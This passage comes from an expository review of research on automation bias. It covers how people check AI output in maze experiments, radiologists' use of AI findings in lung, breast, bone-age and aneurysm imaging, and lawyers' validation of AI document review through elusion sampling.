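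The estimates rise with difficulty, as the theory predicts, but the intervals are wide. The effect in hard mazes, 1.74, lies inside the intervals for both easy and medium mazes, so the route may have helped as much in those. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the hard mazes separately and did not report a direct test of whether the benefit grew with difficulty. The study is good evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance, but weaker evidence about how difficult a task has to be before that happens.

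The second study made the explanation harder to read. A new group of participants got the AI's route in words beside the maze ("left, up, right, up") instead of a line drawn on it. The words described the same route, but participants had to match each one to a step in the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions with the written route than with the drawn one, and about as many as with no explanation, so a rationale can evidently contain everything a reviewer needs without helping them catch errors.

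In the third study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could. For 16 participants, the highlighting stopped where the route hit a wall. For another 15, it turned blue from that point on, and they accepted no wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. The result is reassuring about motivation, but the test was small, with 15 people facing three wrong suggestions each. The blue line also worked only because the software could detect where the AI had broken the rules, and a system that can do that in real work does not need a person to find the error.

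In the fourth study, each of 114 participants did some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The highlighted route again reduced overreliance, which replicated that part of the first study's result in a new group.

The fifth study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Each of 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and doing it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The offer for the second option started at 50 credits, fell each time the participant accepted it, and rose each time they refused. After five choices, the offer settled near the point where the participant had no preference, and the difference between that offer and 100 credits measured what the explanation was worth to them. Participants gave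 up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for a highlighted route than for a written one.

Solving mazes is very different from professional work. Each maze has a correct exit, mistakes hurt nobody, and some participants said they enjoyed the task. The highlighted route was also a far better explanation than most AI systems provide, because it always exposed a wrong answer. An AI that wrongly reports that a contract has no restriction on assignment can't show the reviewer anything that exposes the error as clearly.

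Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier run two studies that were closer to office work. They asked people questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text and highlighted the passage that the AI's answer came from. They stopped both studies early because no large effect appeared. Many participants said they had skimmed the text or searched it for keywords, so the researchers concluded that even five paragraphs had been too easy. They may be right, and 80 pages might have given a different result. But anyone can explain a failed prediction this way afterwards, so a fair test would have to measure beforehand how much effort checking takes.

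### Bias or economy of effort

Both accounts explain overreliance partly by the effort that checking takes. In a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, Skitka and colleagues wrote that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". Proponents of the theory of automation bias describe people as cognitive misers, who settle for quick and adequate thinking when slower thinking would be more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people weigh effort against its return. In their account, people should overrely less when checking is easier or more is at stake.

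In the maze experiments, people responded to both the effort of checking and the size of the bonus, as predicted. This counts against the idea, held by few researchers, that people defer to machines whatever the circumstances. But someone biased toward deferring might also try harder for 50 cents. It would be stronger evidence that people weigh costs against benefits if they stopped checking near the point where the expected gain no longer covered their time, and in the mazes they did not. At $4 for 20 minutes, a participant earned 20 cents a minute. With an AI that was wrong 20% of the time, a perfect check was worth 10 cents when the bonus was 50 cents, or about 30 seconds of work, and about half a second when the bonus was 1 cent. The first study paid no bonus, so someone who cared only about money would have accepted every suggestion, whether or not the route was highlighted. Highlighting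 the route did change what participants did, so they must have cared about getting the answer right.

That is good news for anyone who depends on reviewers, but it complicates the theory. Pride, interest and fear of embarrassment can all count as benefits, and if researchers can add any of them after the fact, the theory can fit any result. The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation, but the other studies measured overreliance in different participants. Measuring both in the same people could show whether those who value an explanation most also use it to catch errors.

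A second kind of evidence concerns the mistakes reviewers make after they have looked something up. Suppose two groups have the same page of the drug reference open for the same length of time, and only one group has seen a wrong alert. Both groups have already made most of the effort of checking, so if the alerted group still makes more mistakes, the alert must have changed how they read the page or how much weight they gave it. The 46% and 35% from the prescribing experiment suggest this but don't prove it, because the students chose whether to open the page and how long to stay on it, and some may have saved effort by only glancing at it.

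The students in the prescribing experiment had heard that the software was highly accurate, so relying on its alerts was a sensible policy. Compared with having no alerts, correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 cases, counting both kinds of error, and wrong alerts added about 86. At those rates, a student who used the alerts in the same way would make fewer errors than one without alerts as long as the software was wrong in fewer than a third of cases. But the researchers had made it wrong in half of the cases that had alerts. When researchers promise few errors and plant many, the results can't show whether a participant is biased or reasonable but misinformed.

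An employer can also change what reviewers believe about the AI. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, most of them students, chose five out of ten job applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard summarised how well each applicant fitted the post. In each task, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. Participants could see these errors only by clicking through from the overview to an applicant's details. Those who spent more time on the details, clicked more and opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not show the errors, had little or no correlation with better choices.

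Kupfer and colleagues warned some participants that similar systems make errors. They reminded others that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and told them they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. The warning raises the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, and the reminder makes a mistake more serious for the reviewer personally, so both should lead to more checking. Only the warning did. People who received the reminder reported feeling more responsible but did not check more than the control group. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulator experiment in which making people responsible for their performance did increase checking. Still, a company whose policy reminds reviewers that they are accountable should not assume that the reminder increases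 checking.

Every student in the prescribing experiment had read that the alerts could be wrong, but most still followed the wrong ones. Lyell and colleagues note that earlier attempts to counter automation bias, including prompts to verify, had little success. Forcing people to think before they see the AI's explanation reduces overreliance, but it also makes them reject more of the AI's correct answers.

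This evidence suggests that people's tendency to save effort explains fairly well when they check, but not as well what they notice when they do. Making checks easier is the better-supported remedy because it worked in an experiment that directly varied the effort required.

### Experiments with more recent AI

Most of the studies in Lyell and Coiera's review involved older decision aids. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. It reports that explanations tend to make an AI more acceptable to its users, but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Technical explanations could increase misplaced trust, and so could very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Putting more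 effort into verification reduced complacency towards wrong recommendations, and Romeo and Conti advise designing explanations that prompt people to verify independently.

This is compatible with the maze results. A highlighted route helps because people can quickly compare it with the maze, but most explanations in use can't be quickly compared with anything. Romeo and Conti's search terms favoured studies of professionals, so their review is more relevant to offices and hospitals than the maze studies are. But they excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

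Doctors who use language models are vulnerable too, according to a randomised trial that Akhtar and colleagues registered in April 2025 (*Trust or Verify?*). The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, with physicians trained in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

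The newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3% among physicians who received the flawed suggestions and 84.9% among those who received only sound ones. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the newsletter gives it as 14, possibly because of a statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower in the group that received flawed suggestions. Only half of that group's cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the 11.6 points correspond to a drop of about 23 points on the cases where the AI was wrong.

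The trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect these physicians from its errors, even though the evidence they needed was in the case in front of them. AI-Rx concludes that automation bias is a neurobiological problem that education cannot fix, but the trial can't show that, because all the physicians were trained and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The comparison group also received correct advice rather than none, so some of the gap must come from the help that the other physicians did not get. The trial therefore does not show whether wrong advice left them worse off than working alone, as it did the medical students.

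## Radiologists working with AI findings that are not explained

Radiology adopted diagnostic AI early, and many of its tools mark a place on an image or give a number without giving a reason. Radiologists see these outputs in their own work with real patients, so their reactions are better evidence of how people respond at work than maze experiments are. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe how three departments of one American teaching hospital dealt with such outputs.

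From January 2019, researchers spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department used a different AI tool. All three tools had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, and none explained its results. In every department, the AI's results differed from the radiologist's judgment in most of the cases the researchers saw.

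The radiologists formed their own judgment before opening the AI's result, so they had already spent the time the task takes by hand (a), and any time they spent on the AI was extra. Unlike the lawyer in the contract example, who checks an answer to avoid reading 80 pages, they could not save time and could gain only accuracy or confidence.

### Three departments, three kinds of output

The chest radiologists looked for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. A CT scan shows the body as a stack of thin slices and can contain hundreds of small white circles that are only normal tissue or bone. After working through the stack, the radiologist clicked an icon and the tool circled the places it classed as nodules. Sometimes it left out a nodule the radiologist had found, but more often it circled places the radiologist had passed over.

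The radiologists checked these circles by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing the scan with earlier ones of the same patient. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule stops abruptly, so scrolling could often distinguish the two. Dr. T had not expected any of the three circles the tool drew on one scan. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Dr. F quickly recognised that two unexpected circles marked bits of bone.

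Lebovitz and colleagues call this work *AI interrogation practices*, meaning the ways experts relate an AI's claim to their own. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists learned nothing about how the tool had reached its result. They re-examined the place in the patient's lung that the tool had circled. This was much quicker than re-deriving the result, since they knew where to look and the scan usually held enough to decide. They thought it was worth the time. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged and then phoned the technician and put the case aside while she waited.

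The breast radiologists worked faster, each evaluating more than 100 patients on a typical day and spending less than three minutes on a case. Their tool placed shapes on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, wherever it detected a likely malignancy. The radiologists mostly glanced at unexpected marks and dismissed them as false alarms, often for a reason such as an earlier mammogram that showed the same harmless-looking spot. Dr. B granted that the tool could detect tiny calcium deposits better than she could, but it also marked many that did not matter.

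They could do even less with a missing mark. Dr. I explained that a radiologist who finds something worrying can't cancel a biopsy just because the tool has marked nothing. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about a spot the tool hadn't marked, and Dr. L, who read the new images, judged it benign. Trusting the tool might have saved the patient a visit, but a missing mark doesn't show the radiologist where to look.

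Pediatric radiologists used the third tool to estimate bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child for delayed growth. They compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook's standard images, one for each year of age, then worked out whether the result was normal for that child. They considered the task simple and had welcomed the tool. It entered an estimate, such as "6 years 4 months", in the draft report, and this roughly matched the radiologist's estimate in about a third of cases.

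A radiologist who disagreed with the tool's age estimate could only compare the same X-ray with the same textbook again. Dr. D estimated one boy's age at between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She looked again, found nothing new and kept her estimate. She had redone the whole assessment, but from the same material, so she was unlikely to catch a mistake she had made the first time. Radiologists in this department rarely changed their minds.

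Dr. D had also wondered which bones the tool relied on, because she would have distrusted an estimate based on the wrist. Lebovitz and colleagues found that the algorithm could produce a map of the areas that most influenced its estimate, but the hospital had not installed this feature. The disagreements may have mattered less than they seemed to. In published tests, the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time, and two estimates that differ by a year can lead to the same verdict.

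### Why only one department investigated

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why only the lung radiologists investigated. The lung radiologists believed the tool detected things they missed, so checking it reduced their uncertainty, whereas the other departments thought its assessments were no better than their own. The breast department was under extreme time pressure. A CT scan also offers many slices, contrast settings and views to examine, while the bone-age readers had a single X-ray.

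Three departments are too few to show how much each factor contributed. The kind of question radiologists had to answer probably mattered too. Scrolling through a scan can often show whether a spot is a vessel or a nodule, but breast radiologists found it hardest to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and colleagues looking at the same image often disagreed. A mark on a mammogram shows the reader where the abnormality is, but not whether it is malignant. This suggests that a location makes checking easy only when the image at that location contains the answer.

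Lebovitz and colleagues lacked full data on patients' later health, so they couldn't determine which department served its patients best. They don't know whether the breast radiologists were dismissing false alarms or early cancers, or whether the lung radiologists' revisions were improvements. They nevertheless describe the lung department as "engaged" and argue that unengaged use is close to automation. That description fits a reviewer who accepts results without reading them. The breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored the results, which is closer to having no AI, except that they still spent time opening them.

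### When the finding is wrong

In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured radiologists' accuracy against known correct answers, which the hospital study could not do. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammograms, where 1 means that nothing is abnormal and 5 strongly suggests cancer. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced.

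Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct and its suggestions on 12 of the last 40 mammograms wrong. The figures show how much a wrong suggestion can sway a radiologist who has reason to trust the AI. They don't show how many errors would get through in a clinic, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The suggested category comes without reasons, so a radiologist can check it only by rating the mammogram themselves.

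Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes by commercial software in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one that bursts in the brain can kill or disable. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Unlike the radiologists at the American hospital, these readers looked at the AI's marks first.

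The table gives the results for the falsely marked vessels, with 30 ratings in each group. The reading times are averages over all 20 scans.

| Readers | Rated "certainly not present", without AI / with AI | Follow-up MRI recommended, without AI / with AI | Mean reading time in seconds, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 / 7 | 9 / 21 | 228 / 164 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 / 14 | 7 / 9 | 157 / 126 |
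| Very experienced | 19 / 19 | 8 / 6 | 154 / 118 |

The software's false marks made the inexperienced readers, who had a year or less of neuroradiology experience, much less sure that a healthy vessel was healthy, and they ordered more than twice as many follow-up scans. The changes in the other two groups were small enough to be due to chance. But the software also helped the inexperienced readers most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

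The very experienced readers resisted these false marks better than the very experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment resisted the wrong categories, possibly because a mark on a vessel is easier to check than a category. A specialist can follow the vessel and recognise a loop. But Kim and colleagues had three readers in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

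Two of the readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of being wrong after overriding it. This could affect many patients, because aneurysms are rare and most alarms would be false. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and that the software detects 91.2% of these while clearing 83.5% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients it would then raise about 18 true alarms and 162 false ones, so only one alarm in ten would be real. (Their figure of one in nine compares the true alarms with the false ones.) If radiologists order a scan after every alarm to protect themselves, patients will not benefit from their ability to recognise the false ones.

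Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, an error that leaves no mark for readers to check. Many readers in their study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about such misses.

Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) planted no errors in their study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten radiology residents rated 223 breasts, then reviewed their ratings four weeks later with the output of a commercial tool, which marked suspicious places and gave a level of suspicion. They changed the category in 9.7% of readings. Of these changes, 61% were towards the consensus of two experts and 37% were away from it.

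The residents' confidence changed twice as often as their ratings, and it usually rose. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason. They may have been reassured without checking, or they may have looked again and felt surer, which the form had no suitable option for. Its only other choices were an overlooked finding and "other/unclear". No one did a second reading without the AI, so part of the rise may also come from seeing the images twice.

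### What a shorter reading time can mean

Readers in Kim and colleagues' study took 24% less time with the AI. Vendors advertise savings like this, and a hospital may mistake them for proof that a tool works. In mammography, one experiment found that AI shortened reading times, and another found that it lengthened them.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a pair of radiologists discussed it if either reader had flagged it. With AI marks and scores on the screen, the mean time for the double reading fell from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 81% to 75%. Specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose from 67% to 86%.

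The readers started a stopwatch when the images appeared and stopped it when they decided whether to flag the examination. They did not time describing a finding or writing the assessment, so the 38% reduction in time applies only to the decision to flag. The session with AI also came second, six weeks after the session without it, so practice may account for some of the reduction.

Pacilè and colleagues reported in 2020 that reading took 63 seconds without AI and 72 seconds with it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their times were much shorter because they stopped the clock at the decision to flag and their readers had no earlier mammograms to look at. Neither difference explains why AI slowed the radiologists in Pacilè's study but sped up those in theirs. They speculate that it depended on how and when the AI's information appeared.

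Reading time alone does not show why a radiologist reads faster or slower with AI. A reading may get shorter because the AI marks the right place and the radiologist spends less time searching, or because the AI marks nothing and the radiologist gives up searching. A longer reading could come from careful checking of the marks or from puzzling over marks that make no sense.

Accuracy figures help to separate these explanations, but they were mixed in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The researchers had set the AI to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. On its own, it detected 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. Both changes in the radiologists' results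 moved them towards the AI's threshold.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift from an increase in mistakes of every kind, and suggest that a screening programme could use it to make different radiologists equally strict. Reducing radiologists' workload need not harm patients, either. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that in the Swedish MASAI screening trial, reading workload fell by 44% while cancer detection rose. But a hospital that measures only reading time cannot tell whether it has this shift, more mistakes of every kind, or better detection.

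### Probabilities with nothing to look at

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested an AI model, published in 2019, that reads chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several conditions. A probability gives a radiologist less to check than a mark on the image does. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients with or without these probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

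The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so most of them would have done better by copying its figures. Seeing these figures reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18% and slowed them by about 4%, but it did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI could not use, reduced their errors by 4%.

This average combines gains and losses. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and they did harm when the AI itself was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a condition less accurate. Extra information should not hurt anyone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would produce this pattern. They describe a radiologist's final belief with the equation

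log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

where the *own odds* are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the condition before seeing the AI's figure, and the *AI evidence* is the factor by which that figure should multiply them. A radiologist who weighs both correctly has b and d equal to 1. If b is larger than d, the radiologist leans too heavily on the AI, which is how Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias. If b is smaller, the radiologist shows *automation neglect*. The participants showed automation neglect, and they also treated the AI's figure as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

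An invented example shows how these two mistakes combine. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The AI's figure would justify tripling those odds if it were independent evidence, but the AI has responded to the same shadow, so its figure should raise them only to 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%. If the radiologist overlooks this overlap and also gives the AI half its proper weight (b = 0.5), the odds rise to about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, which is too high even though the AI was underweighted.

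The lung radiologists may have made a similar mistake when they felt reassured because the tool had also found no nodules. If a nodule is hard to see on the scan, the radiologists and the tool may both miss it for that reason. An AI that showed which part of the image it relied on might help radiologists notice that they were counting the same shadow as evidence twice, although Agarwal and colleagues did not test this.

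Automation neglect is compatible with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists followed most of the AI's wrong suggestions. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight over many cases, most of which it gets right, and still give it too much weight in the cases it gets wrong, because a bare output looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's output with their own judgment better, most cases are best handled by either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

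### Adding reasons to the finding

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explaining AI findings helps radiologists reject the wrong ones. The pilot study had 92 radiologists, most of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each rated both breasts on 15 mammograms and could open a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong. One group could see only the suggestion. A second could also open a heatmap, which coloured areas of the image green, yellow or red by how likely they were to be malignant. A third had a heatmap and a bar chart of the features said to have influenced the result.

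Over the whole study, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The heatmaps and bar charts made no significant difference to their errors. Participants opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, so lack of interest does not explain the result for heatmaps. They opened the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

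A heatmap may have been the wrong kind of explanation for catching these errors. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by a single category, and three colours can't show whether a suspicious area deserves a 3 or a 4, so the radiologist still had to judge that from the image. The maps also didn't show how any AI had reached its answer, because a senior radiologist had drawn them around the areas most likely to look diseased. And with 92 people spread over seven groups, some of which tested attitudes to AI instead of explanations, the study could have detected only a large benefit.

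In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-ray cases with simulated AI advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half the explanations for the advice were local, with a box drawn around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The others showed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease.

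| | Box around the region | Comparison with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Mean time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Mean time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made physicians faster and, when the advice was right, more accurate. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of physicians gave a wrong diagnosis with either kind of explanation, and the small difference could be chance. Physicians also accepted boxed advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the boxes worked partly by making the advice more convincing. The time saved is a benefit only if physicians used the boxes to check the diagnosis. Since everyone received an explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

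A wrong finding can come with a correct explanation. An AI may correctly point out a cloudy area in a lung and then name the wrong disease, so a radiologist who confirms that the cloudy area exists has checked the explanation but not the diagnosis. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of visual and written explanations in medical imaging, correct explanations attached to a wrong answer misled users into agreeing with it, and faulty explanations attached to a right answer lowered their performance. Explanations helped when they and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong.

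Language models can give longer reasons, including the steps from an observation to a diagnosis. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment that gave radiologists advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three forms. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no rationale, another saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one recommendation. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes or fabrications. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall.

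This is more encouraging than the heatmap result, plausibly because a radiologist can check each step of the reasoning against the image and the patient's notes, and may find an error. But overall accuracy would also rise if detailed reasoning merely made people more willing to accept advice that was mostly right. Separating these two effects requires accuracy figures for the cases in which GPT-4 was wrong.

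## Lawyers checking AI document review and legal research

Lawyers use AI for two tasks that take different amounts of work to check. In *document review*, software labels every document in a large collection, for example as relevant to a lawsuit or as privileged (protected from the other side as a confidential communication between lawyer and client). A lawyer can check any one label by opening the document, but there may be a million documents. In *legal research*, software answers a question about the law, and to check the answer the lawyer may have to find the court decisions it depends on.

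### Scores without reasons

Each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents from the other, and lawyers call a document that falls within the demand *responsive*. Finding these documents is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which collecting and processing 322,524 electronic documents cost $791,700. Three of the article's five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software.

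*Predictive coding* reduces how much lawyers have to read. They label some of the documents, and a model learns to imitate their labels and scores the rest. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) used a simple model that counts the words in a document, ignores their order, and gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the document is responsive. Lawyers choose a cut-off and discard everything below it. The score comes without reasons, and a printout of the model's weights would hardly help, because the score adds up small weights for thousands of words. So a lawyer who wants to know why a document scored 0.83 has to read it.

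Reading every document would cost too much, so lawyers read a random sample to estimate how well the software did on the whole collection. They most want to know *recall*, the share of all responsive documents that the review found. They can't calculate it directly because they don't know how many responsive documents there are. Many instead use an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents to find what share of them were responsive.

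Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents. An initial random sample suggests that 2% of them, or about 10,000, are responsive. The software marks 8,500 as responsive and discards the other 491,500. Lawyers then read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten that are responsive. Elusion is 10 in 1,500, or 0.67%, which implies about 3,290 missed documents in the whole discard pile. The estimate of recall is therefore

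(10,000 − 3,290) / 10,000 = 67%

An elusion rate of 0.67% means that 0.67% of the discarded documents were responsive. It does not mean that recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found, was 99.3%. Nearly all discarded documents are irrelevant, so elusion can be low even when the review misses many of the responsive ones.

The estimate is also rough because it depends on a count of only ten documents. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%, and even that is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 responsive documents as exact. If that total came from another sample of 1,500 documents, 30 of them responsive, the true number could be from about 7,000 to 14,000.

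Even when the sample contains no responsive documents, the review may have missed many. Lawyers who read 300 discarded documents and find none responsive can be 95% confident that elusion is below 1%. But in this collection, 1% of the discard pile is 4,915 documents, about half of all the responsive documents they were looking for.

Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall with a margin of error of five percentage points requires a sample of 385 responsive documents. Where only 2% of a collection is responsive, lawyers would have to read about 19,000 documents to find that many. Many lawyers believe that any sample of 385 documents gives the same margin. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

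### What a sample can't show

The elusion test is rough, but it takes little reading. The lawyers in the example read 0.3% of the discarded documents and learned that the review had probably missed about a third of the relevant ones. They didn't need reasons from the software, but they did need a reliable judgment of each sampled document, so Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the people reading the sample not know how the software labelled it. Readers can then recheck the documents where they and the software disagree, and log every label they change.

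Sampling is just as useful when people do the whole review, although lawyers rarely do it then. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced practitioners searching by keyword believed they had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, but had found about 20%. Ahmadia and colleagues also cite a recent study by Omrani and colleagues in which recall was about 55% for human reviewers and 96% for a generative AI system. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, advises lawyers running an elusion test to sample the documents that people have already reviewed as well as the discard pile. Otherwise the test can overestimate recall, because it doesn't count responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected.

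Lawyers can learn almost nothing about any single document from the sample. A discarded document in the example has, on average, a 1 in 150 chance of being responsive, and the test doesn't identify which 3,290 are. It also gives a lunch invitation the same weight as an admission of fault. The court's validation worksheet in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023) therefore called for an estimate of both the number and importance of the missed documents.

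This is usually good enough for the duty to produce documents, because American rules require only a reasonable search. It is much less reassuring for privilege, where one mislabelled letter can reveal to the other side what a client told their lawyer. The company with 100 supply contracts has the same problem. It might learn from a sample that the AI gets about 2% of assignment questions wrong, but not which contracts it has no right to transfer.

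### Showing the passage behind the label

A document is often responsive because of one passage, so software that pointed to the passage could save the lawyer from reading the rest. Chhatwal and colleagues, who worked for AT&T, the law firm Sidley Austin and the consultancy Ankura, tested this idea on documents from a finished case. Attorneys had labelled 688,294 documents, found 41,739 of them responsive, and marked the passage in each responsive document that justified the label. The researchers kept the 23,791 documents that were neither very short nor very long and whose marked passages they could locate exactly. They cut each document into overlapping pieces of 50 words and had the model score every piece as if it were a whole document.

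The highest-scoring piece overlapped the attorney's passage in 44% of documents, and at least one of the top five did in 75%. A model trained on the marked passages did slightly better, at 48% and 79%. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019) used the same documents but required a larger overlap. The top piece then matched in only about a third of documents, and at least one of the top five in about two-thirds. This group came from Ankura and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, and Ankura had already built the method into its product.

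Neither group timed any reviewers, but Chhatwal and colleagues counted words. A responsive document had 970 words on average, so a lawyer who reads only the top 50-word piece skips 920 words, or 95%. But in 56% of documents, that lawyer would be reading the wrong piece. If they then read the whole document in those cases, they would read about 590 words on average (50 + 0.56 × 970), which is only 39% less than reading every document in full. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, since a document can contain a second responsive passage that the attorney didn't mark.

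A bigger gap is that both groups measured success only on documents that attorneys had judged responsive. Their results show how often software can find the evidence for a correct label, but not whether a lawyer who sees a passage will notice that a label is wrong. The software also has no passage to show for a discarded document.

Mahoney and colleagues found a way to catch some wrongly discarded documents. They trained a model to find emails about manatee protection in the public archive of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One long email chain scored about 35 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, because most of it dealt with administrative matters. But one piece of it scored 87, and the chain did discuss manatees. Scoring the pieces separately gives reviewers a short list of discarded documents worth opening, although an irrelevant document can also contain a high-scoring piece.

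### Language models that quote the file

Language models can write a reason for each label and quote the text it relies on. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool that does this, which they built at Stanford with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court gives a default judgment when the person being sued never responds, which is common in debt cases. Before the court grants one, its attorneys have to check more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. They have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

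The tool picks out quotations from the file, verifies them, and only then writes a recommendation based on them. The user can see each quotation highlighted in the original document. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the tool were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate than those without it. It helped most with requirements that involved a long search through the file, where it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

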